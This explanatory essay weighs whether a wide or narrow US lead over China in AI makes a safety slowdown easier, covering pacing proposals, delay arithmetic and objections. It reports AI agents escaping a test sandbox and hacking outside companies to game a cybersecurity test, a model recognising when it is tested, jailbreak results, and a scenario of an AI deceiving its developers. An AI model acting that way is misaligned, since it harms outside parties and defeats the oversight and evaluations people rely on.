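# Whether a wide or a narrow US lead in AI makes a safety slowdown easier

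## What a lead is and what a slowdown would be

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The American companies lead, by some months on most estimates. Since 2023 some researchers have argued that AI development should slow down so that safety work can keep up, and in the summer of 2026 the heads of several leading companies began to agree. The usual objection is that an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

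That reply has led people who want a slowdown to argue over the size of the American lead. Some want a wide lead, because a country far ahead has time to spare. Others doubt that the time would go to safety, or expect two near-equals to agree on restraint more readily than a leader and a straggler. Still others think Chinese developers rely so heavily on American models that a US slowdown would shrink the lead less than people fear. In these arguments, "lead" has at least three meanings and "slowdown" has four, and writers do not always specify which they mean.

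### Three kinds of lead

In the most common sense, a country is seven months ahead if seven months ago it had a model as good as its rival's best model today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the US lead for each day. It takes the best Chinese model on that date, looks up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single scale that combines results from many tests), and counts back to the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lead was 14 months at that point. The lead has averaged seven months since 2023.

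A lead measured in time is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It predicts how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level only if the follower advances at the same speed the leader did. Chinese developers might go faster because others have already shown that the approach works, or slower once the models they learn from stop improving.

Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, and companies choose when to release. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the US lead for this reason, which is the author's personal estimate. The lead in unreleased models is therefore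 probably longer than the lead in released ones, and the difference can grow. If an American company finishes a stronger model and holds it back for half a year, the gap in released models narrows while the actual gap stays the same.

The lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is measured as a ratio. Estimates depend on what is counted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at about nine to one, and that of a single leading American company over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of 16 to one between the two countries' top companies. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP also estimates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings,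 so each doubling would add a little over three months.

A compute lead also lasts longer than a lead in models if the leader slows down. A company that holds back its research for a year loses ground in models but keeps its chips. It can use them to serve customers or run safety experiments, then move them back to research later. Parrack therefore thinks the multiyear lead in compute matters more than the lead of a few months in research. The compute advantage holds only while China cannot obtain comparable hardware, which is why export controls, the limits that the US and its allies place on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, are prominent in this debate.

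### Four kinds of slowdown

A pause is a halt to some or all frontier development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. The signatories of a March 2023 open letter wanted all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years. To enforce it, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones. A single company can pause too. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez 2026) describes how OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The policy writer Anton Leicht objects to a general pause because the leader might have to resume from a worse position.

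Most of the 2026 proposals are called "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and definitions vary. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it by its result, as control over when AI systems above a given capability level come into existence. Parrack defines it by effort, as running research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while continuing to sell and use AI.

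Advocates of a slowdown have worked out this kind of limit on inputs in the most detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In the proposal's illustrative case, that research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough by itself.

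Other limits would apply directly to automated AI research. IFP suggests that experts first specify which kinds of this research carry severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, government incentives would move its staff and chips towards safety work or towards spreading existing capabilities. IFP acknowledges that progress under this approach could still be much faster than it is today, so some forms of "pacing" would not look like a slowdown to an outsider.

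A delay before release is a weaker measure, in which companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model longer for testing before the public can use it. The ChinaTalk article does not count this as pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before, though in its view US regulation is heading that way. A delay helps against misuse by outsiders but does little about what a model might do inside the company that built it. The incident that alarmed the industry in July 2026 involved models that OpenAI had not released.

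In a mutual agreement, Washington and Beijing could adopt any of the three measures above, or something much narrower. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible option. He considers an agreement to test models before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his argument that any such agreement needs either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

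Verification means that each side can check what the other does with its chips. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that need the other side's consent and methods that do not. The technology is immature. IFP's recommendations include test sites for verification hardware, a first fully verifiable data centre and better ways for American intelligence agencies to monitor compute abroad. A government would need all of these working before it could rely on a treaty.

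### What the extra time is for

Slowing down is worthwhile only if people do something useful in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concedes that he saw little sense in the idea in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He likens studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive and act coherently, so researchers can study these behaviours. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, they would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

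The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses Amodei has in mind for a slowdown: better operating discipline inside the companies, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing. But Rodriguez reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and good behaviour in a test means less when the model recognises the test. Extra weeks with the same tests would add little, so some of the time would have to go into devising better ones.

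Parrack adds that the lead depends on security. If Chinese spies can copy a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) or the secrets of how a company trained it, much of the lead could vanish overnight. He cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that American companies are not on course to withstand an attack by a state. Time spent on defences would therefore protect the lead as well as the public.

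Amodei also wants society to have time to decide how to use the technology, and there is some public demand for that. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Some who favour slowing down doubt that technical work during a slowdown would be enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thinks security measures will be useless once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. Larsen and Dean would use their year to put a more durable policy regime in place. On that view, the extra time is useful mainly for politics, and a slowdown that ended without an agreement would achieve little.

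### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the break-ins as an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told the agents to attack these companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to strengthen its defences against new capabilities. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents, and Parrack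 notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories included employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By one rough count, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation.

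The statement's signatories worry that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that someone should have a plan for one.

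Amodei went further in September, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it now helps to build its successors. The evidence for that is mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speed-up as of August. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

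His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He cites bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. This step would not directly slow development, but without it nobody could verify a promise to slow down. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to help. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's, as far as verification permits. Kumari reports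 that President Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that America must keep its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Two questions about the lead

Amodei, too, ties the second step to the lead, because he thinks American companies can safely slow down only as far as their margin over China allows. Suppose the lead is seven months, both sides have been advancing at the same speed, and Chinese developers keep to that speed whatever the Americans do. If the Americans stop altogether, China catches up after seven months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up after fourteen. In either case the Americans are then seven months behind where they would otherwise have been, so seven months is the most delay they can accept without falling behind China. The first question is whether a lead of a given size would *allow* a slowdown, and the answer changes if Chinese progress depends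 on American progress, or if the lead that matters is in compute.

The second question is whether such a lead would *cause* a slowdown. Rodriguez describes companies that lose customers, investors and researchers to one another each week they hold back, and none wants to slow down first. A longer lead over China would leave OpenAI as close to Anthropic as before, and the leaders of both companies would still have to decide to wait.

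## The case for a wide lead as time to spend on safety

People who want a wide lead argue that a country two years ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead. They add that when two rivals are level, neither can risk stopping at all, so anything that widens the gap makes caution easier. Most of them fear that developers will lose control of very capable AI, and also that the Chinese Communist Party will use such AI for repression and military advantage if it gets there first. They think a wide enough lead would let the US slow down for safety without losing its lead to China.

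### How the idea developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea that a wide lead gives time for safety work to a wide audience in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on Superalignment, its project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University's course notes on his essay. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called the control problem unsolved but solvable. He warned that things could easily go wrong during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems do AI research and progress becomes very fast. One heading in his chapter on China reads "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He argued that a country with a two-year lead could use some of that time for alignment during the explosion, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would race ahead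 for fear that China was about to do the same. He also thought American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could take them. He has since started an AI investment fund, so he has a financial stake in how the technology develops.

In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still stay ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate, which left "no options". He was tentative about this and said it might be futile. He also thought the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first job was to find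 better evidence.

Two months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that he wanted time to develop an "MRI for AI", a way of looking inside a model that would reliably show deception and other faults. He was willing to bet that researchers would have it within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that chip controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI.

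If those dates hold, a two-year delay would move powerful AI from 2027 to 2029, still before the scan arrives between 2030 and 2035. The lead helps only if interpretability also speeds up. In the same essay, Amodei asked companies and academics to accelerate that work, and Anthropic's own target for reliably detecting most problems in a model was 2027.

In a footnote, he also wrote that he was quite sceptical that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", but in April 2025 he did not think such evidence existed. So the idea's best-known advocate treated a wide lead as necessary for a slowdown, but did not claim it would cause one.

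In the same month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research while a Chinese national project follows a few months behind. Late in 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using it because China is so close, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending OpenBrain restricts the model, brings in outside alignment researchers, confirms that the model has been deceiving it and shuts the model down. The company goes back to weaker models and builds up again from systems whose reasoning people can read. This uses up much of the lead, and the government makes up for it by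 moving other American companies' compute to OpenBrain.

The slowdown ending is a story, and it turns out well partly because it has the researchers find a fix within months. It also relies on a US compute advantage to rebuild the lead. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explains why the group expects that advantage to last. It projects that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028, even if Beijing gathers most of its chips into one project with 10% of the world's advanced compute, against 15 to 20% for the leading American project. The group would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly. By July 2026 it had made that preference its main proposal. Its new plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, as a co-author of the earlier scenario explains in Astral Codex Ten's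 *Introducing Plan A*.

Other safety researchers plan around lead time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, sorts plans by how much lead time there is. In the case called Plan C, a responsible company is ahead and its leaders will make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives the example of slowing down for several months. Plan C assumes the company is willing to spend its lead and deals with how to use the months.

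Anthropic adopted the goal of a wide US lead as company policy in May 2026, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies have "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, and Chinese companies win few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the bad one, Chinese models trail by only a few months. *2028* does not propose that American companies slow down once they have the longer lead. It recommends faster adoption of AI at home and more exports of American systems, so the breathing room it describes is for governments.

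Amodei returned to the subject of slowing down in a September essay. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes its passages on the lead. Amodei wants democracies to have the biggest lead they can get because he thinks it gives them the "breathing room" that pacing AI development requires. In 2025 he had said the US might choose to use its lead this way, but in the essay he proposed doing so, with the size of the lead limiting the slowdown.

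### What a close race does to companies and governments

The other half of the case is that a close race makes slowing down harder. If the US and China are evenly matched at every stage, Amodei told ChinaTalk, it is rational for both to keep pushing, because each step brings so much economic and military value. According to Anthropic's paper, companies with a rival close behind feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

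Amodei's case for a wide lead depends largely on what governments can do. He thinks American companies can slow down together because Congress can bind them all with one law. No authority can bind both the US and China, whose position he called a "Hobbesian international anarchy". But opponents of AI laws argue that if America slows itself down, China will jump ahead, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". On his account, a wide lead helps by removing the best objection to a domestic law.

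A law matters because American companies also race one another. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who no longer believe they can safely slow the race on their own and want governments and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. A wide lead would make such rules safer to pass, but Congress would still have to want them.

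Anthropic supports its claim about companies with figures on Chinese safety practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards). The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

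These figures show that Chinese developers publish fewer tests and that at least one prominent Chinese model is easier to misuse, but not that a close race is the reason. The Chinese companies were behind at the time, and a company that is behind may skip tests because it lacks staff, chips or a legal duty to run them. A better check would compare how carefully the same companies tested their models when the gap was wide and when it was narrow. This is possible in principle, since the American lead in the spring of 2024 was twice its average since 2023, but Anthropic does not make the comparison. The argument about incentives is plausible, but for now it is based more on reasoning than on observation.

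### The arithmetic of a delay

Amodei's limit applies to the total delay, which is different from the length of a slowdown. Call the lead L and the margin that the leader wants to keep M, both in months. Suppose the leader works at a fraction s of its normal speed. Every month it then falls 1 − s months behind where it would have been, so after T months the delay is (1 − s) × T. If the rival keeps its old speed, the gap closes by the same amount. The leader can therefore afford a delay of L − M, and the slowdown can last:

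T = (L − M) / (1 − s)

By the formula, a seven-month lead allows 14 months at half speed if the leader uses all of it, or eight months if it wants to keep a three-month lead.

| Lead (months) | Margin kept | Affordable delay | Duration at half speed | Duration at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
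| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Amodei's 2025 example is the row with a 24-month lead and an 18-month margin, which leaves six months for safety. A country only 12 months ahead that is content to keep a six-month margin has the same amount of time. The margin therefore matters as much as the lead, but advocates of a wide lead seldom say how large the margin should be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Some of the advocates' beliefs about AI imply a larger margin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Someone who believes that has reason to keep the whole lead rather than spend any of it on safety.

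Today's lead is also shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. A one-year slowdown would use up a 12-month lead. Even a 24-month lead would allow only a one-year slowdown if the US wanted to stay a year ahead. For any longer delay, a rival would have to slow down too. How much an extra year or two would improve safety is also uncertain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

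The source of the lead also matters, because slowing the rival leaves more time for safety than speeding up does. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months, and China seven months after that. If the Americans speed up and could get there in 18 months, their lead grows to 13 months. If they then spend the extra six months on safety, they arrive in month 24, as they would have anyway. But if chip controls hold China back by six months, the Americans can take six months longer, arrive in month 30 and still be seven months ahead. Amodei made the same point to ChinaTalk, without the figures. He said that the more a country accelerates to stay in front, the less time it has to be careful, so he prefers to hold the rival back.

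A leader may also be able to regain lead time it has used. Parrack estimates that a leading American company's compute advantage would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart from the same starting point. If so, a company that had used up its whole seven-month lead could rebuild it in about 15 months at full speed. This relies on America keeping its advantage in chips and on research speeding up with compute as he expects. Parrack also thinks that a slower pace may set a company back less than it seems to, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier company might have avoided some of those losses.

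### What recursive self-improvement does to the sum

AI progress has so far kept a steady pace from month to month, but it will speed up once AI systems do most of the research. The AI Futures Project has modelled an extreme case in which near-superintelligent AIs, each as productive as the best human researchers, multiply the supply of research talent a thousandfold. Progress would then be only 25 times as fast, because the researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. At that speed, one month would bring about as much progress as two years at the old pace.

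Research that would take 50 months at the old pace takes two months at 25 times the speed. A leader that uses all of a seven-month lead can stretch those two months to nine, giving people four and a half times as long to notice trouble and fix it. At the old pace, the same seven months would have extended the work from 50 months to 57, an increase of only 14%. The same lead therefore allows far more care, relative to the progress made, when progress is fastest. The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If automated research only triples the pace, the work takes about 17 months, and a seven-month delay extends it to about 24, an increase of about 42%.

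If AI were improving at 25 times the old pace, slowing to half speed would achieve little. The stretch would take four months instead of two, and AI would still be improving about 12 times as fast as before. To use all seven months of its lead, the leader would have to go at less than a quarter of its possible speed. This is one reason to limit automated research directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

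Faster progress also makes it more dangerous to misjudge the lead. If AI progressed at 25 times today's pace, a rival that got one month ahead would have an advantage equal to about two years of progress at today's pace. Estimates of the lead are uncertain by months because companies keep some models private, so a cautious leader will want a wider margin as the period of fast progress approaches, which leaves less time for safety. On the other hand, a leader with only one month left at that pace would be further ahead in capability than the US is today with seven, though this is reassuring only if the leader can measure its lead to within a month.

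### Spending the lead early or late

Safety researchers who want to use a lead therefore disagree about when to do so. Those who would wait can point to the arithmetic and to the closer resemblance between later systems and the dangerous ones. They also expect AI to do much of the safety research by then. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives a plan for Magma, an imaginary careful developer. Magma scales up aggressively until AI meaningfully accelerates its own research, and until then it puts most of its safety effort into preparation. The plan ends when AI has replaced Magma's human researchers, frontier developers agree on a long pause (more than four months, for instance), or Magma lets others overtake it.

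One researcher makes a similar case in a comment on *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI developers must get right. He would focus on gaining time when AI systems are nearly good enough to take over from human researchers. Developers could then use huge amounts of AI labour to gain more time, for example by building demonstrations of danger that make governments and companies more willing to coordinate. He wants more than three years between the first AI systems that can safely take over research and the point when competition forces developers to build substantially superhuman ones. A seven-month lead is far shorter than that, so he too is relying on coordination.

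Amodei wants to start now. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and he expects the danger to grow within a year. Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute would also come early, because it is meant to delay the period of rapid progress.

There are good practical reasons to start early. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and nine months during an intelligence explosion would be too short to write a law and train auditors. The danger could also appear inside a company before anyone outside knows the explosion has begun. And a lead saved for later can disappear if a spy copies the best model's weights.

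Compute makes for a less stark choice between using the lead now and saving it for the critical period. If American companies can rebuild their lead in a little over a year, they could slow down now and still have a lead when it matters most, as long as the critical period does not begin before they have rebuilt. If that period begins in 2027, as some forecasts predict, they would have only whatever lead remained.

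The value of a slowdown now depends heavily on whether lessons from today's models carry over to later ones. If the systems of 2028 are as far beyond today's as today's are beyond those of 2023, Amodei's objection to a slowdown in 2023 could also apply to one in 2026. His reply, that today's models already misbehave in ways worth studying, seems right for the kind of misbehaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. It is less clearly right for systems that do most of their own design.

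Waiting has another drawback that the arithmetic leaves out. A company that saves its lead for the critical stretch has to slow down just when each month is worth the most to it, and its leaders may have only weeks to interpret the warning signs. Kokotajlo et al.'s *AI 2027* puts a committee in that position and includes an ending for each choice, slowing down or continuing, treating both as plausible.

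## The case that a wide lead would not be spent on safety

A wide lead gives a country time to spare, but critics of the wide-lead strategy doubt that anyone would choose to use that time for safety. A government might feel so far ahead that it stops worrying about safety, or it might never feel far enough ahead to slow down. A company might gain nothing from the country's lead, because its closest rivals are American too. The first two doubts are in tension, since the government would be too confident in one case and not confident enough in the other.

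### Complacency

One argument is that a government that expects to win anyway has less reason to guard its secrets, write safety rules or bargain with its rival. This is a natural thought, but hardly anyone seems to have defended it in print. People who warn about complacency usually fear that the country will lose its lead, rather than that it will become careless about AI itself. For example, in June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and that Americans still had to "remain paranoid", according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*.

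Ma Jihua, a hostile Chinese telecoms analyst quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), comes closest to making that argument. He thinks American companies called for a slowdown because fast-improving Chinese models had made them nervous. If he is right, companies with a secure lead would not have called for one. But Ma is guessing at motives, and he does not mention the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei gave as one of his two reasons.

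The little evidence available mostly points the other way. By Epoch AI's measure, the US lead reached 14 months in May 2024. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI that month, when the US "enjoyed a comfortable lead", according to NDTV. President Biden had by then ordered AI companies to report basic safety information. President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, in one of his first acts. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a 2026 paper by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, places the idea of a race with China at the centre of his deregulation. So the government did more about safety when the lead was wide, although the change of president explains this at least as well as the change in the lead.

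Sacks has complained of the same pattern. According to CIO Dive, he told technology leaders in June 2025 that only a year earlier people had believed the "fallacy" that America was far enough ahead to do more or less as it liked. He was warning against overregulation, so he presumably meant that belief in a large lead had made officials too willing to regulate, and advocates of a wide lead hope for that willingness.

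Security is slightly better evidence for the complacency argument. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024, when the lead was wide, that American companies guarded their secrets badly. But Parrack made much the same complaint in 2026, when the lead was about half as wide, and Arbel and Tokson think the pressure to race makes security worse.

Fourteen months is near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, and a government that did not relax with a one-year lead might relax with a two-year lead. This is a guess until a country has a lead that long, and complacency remains the weakest of the three objections.

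### A threshold that keeps moving

Zilan Qian's objection is much better developed. The people in Washington who could not tell her how large a lead would be enough still wanted tighter export controls and measures against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the US would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. Qian infers from the policies they support that they think a larger lead is always better. Amodei's call for the largest possible lead, which echoes the Biden administration's language, also leaves open how large a lead would be enough.

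Qian thinks officials judge the gap between the US and China by much more than test scores. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as catching up or even winning. In her view, many of them are still shaken by DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. They suspect that benchmarks miss something, or that China has a hidden advantage that will soon show. She calls these worries the "but China" bundle. Some concern the inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. Others concern its results: commercial success, the popularity of Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and the spread of AI through the economy.

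Qian argues that any movement of researchers to China would be too small to change the frontier during a slowdown. People who worry about talent point to well-known researchers who have left America for Chinese companies, and to DeepSeek's success with researchers trained in China. Qian replies that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. On the other side, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on AI risk, notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that a growing share of them stay there to work. That could matter a great deal over ten years, but Qian's claim covers only the period of a slowdown.

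China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China has less per person. More importantly, a country cannot turn spare power into AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Arbel and Tokson dislike talk of a race as much as Qian does, but they take the worry about China's electricity more seriously. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits on AI, and they think America's competitors may have the advantage there. They and Qian disagree mostly about timing, since Qian is asking what could happen during a slowdown.

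Qian points out that developers in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet data, despite the assumption that state surveillance and a huge population of internet users give Chinese developers more to train on. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the big Chinese platforms keep their data to themselves. Raw text also matters less than it did. She cites estimates that the first stage of training, which uses raw text, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the later stages, which need specialised data, will rise from about 5% to 55%. Chinese companies still buy much of that specialised data.

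People who worry about outputs accept that America leads at the frontier, but they think China leads at something else, so a slowdown would take away America's only advantage. Some of these fears are exaggerated. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Other fears would remain however far ahead America got at the frontier. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, a researcher on Chinese technology at Stanford, defines a lead as the set of tasks that a user can do with one country's models and not with the other's. By that definition the US has a lead, and so does China, at least in tasks that need a strong model running on the user's own machines without the developer's permission. A better closed American model would not take away China's lead. An official who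 wants America ahead in everything first might therefore never agree to a slowdown.

Single releases also change how wide people think the gap is. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence and surprised Silicon Valley. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Some people in the Chinese industry are more pessimistic. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap might even be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

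Qian concludes that the "but China" problem is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Her evidence about what officials feel comes from conversations on one trip and from the direction of policy, so it is suggestive at best. There can also be good reasons to raise the lead considered sufficient, such as the approach of recursive self-improvement. But someone with that reason could say how much wider the lead should be and why, and the people Qian met could not.

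### What officials said in 2026

David Sacks's two estimates of the US lead offer a rough test of her claim. In June 2025 he thought China was three to six months behind and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, 2025). In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026) and said that "every month counts". His estimate had risen by three months, but his conclusion was the same. 80,000 Hours notes that while in office he had also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, an odd policy for someone who thinks every month of the lead matters.

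Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the US lead in AI large but still treated losing it as the main danger. In a clip played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he said that China was "trailing substantially" and that America wanted to keep its lead. The same month he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

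Someone who thinks losing the lead would be vastly worse than losing some safety work will consider almost any lead too short to justify slowing down. Suppose that giving up one month of a seven-month lead raises the chance of China overtaking by two percentage points, and that giving up one month of a 24-month lead raises it by a tenth of a point. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who thinks losing the lead would be 100 times as bad as losing a month of safety work should refuse to slow down at seven months, where the expected loss is twice the gain, but agree at 24 months, where it is a tenth of the gain. Someone who thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad should refuse in both cases, because the expected loss is 200 times the gain at seven months and still ten times the gain at 24.

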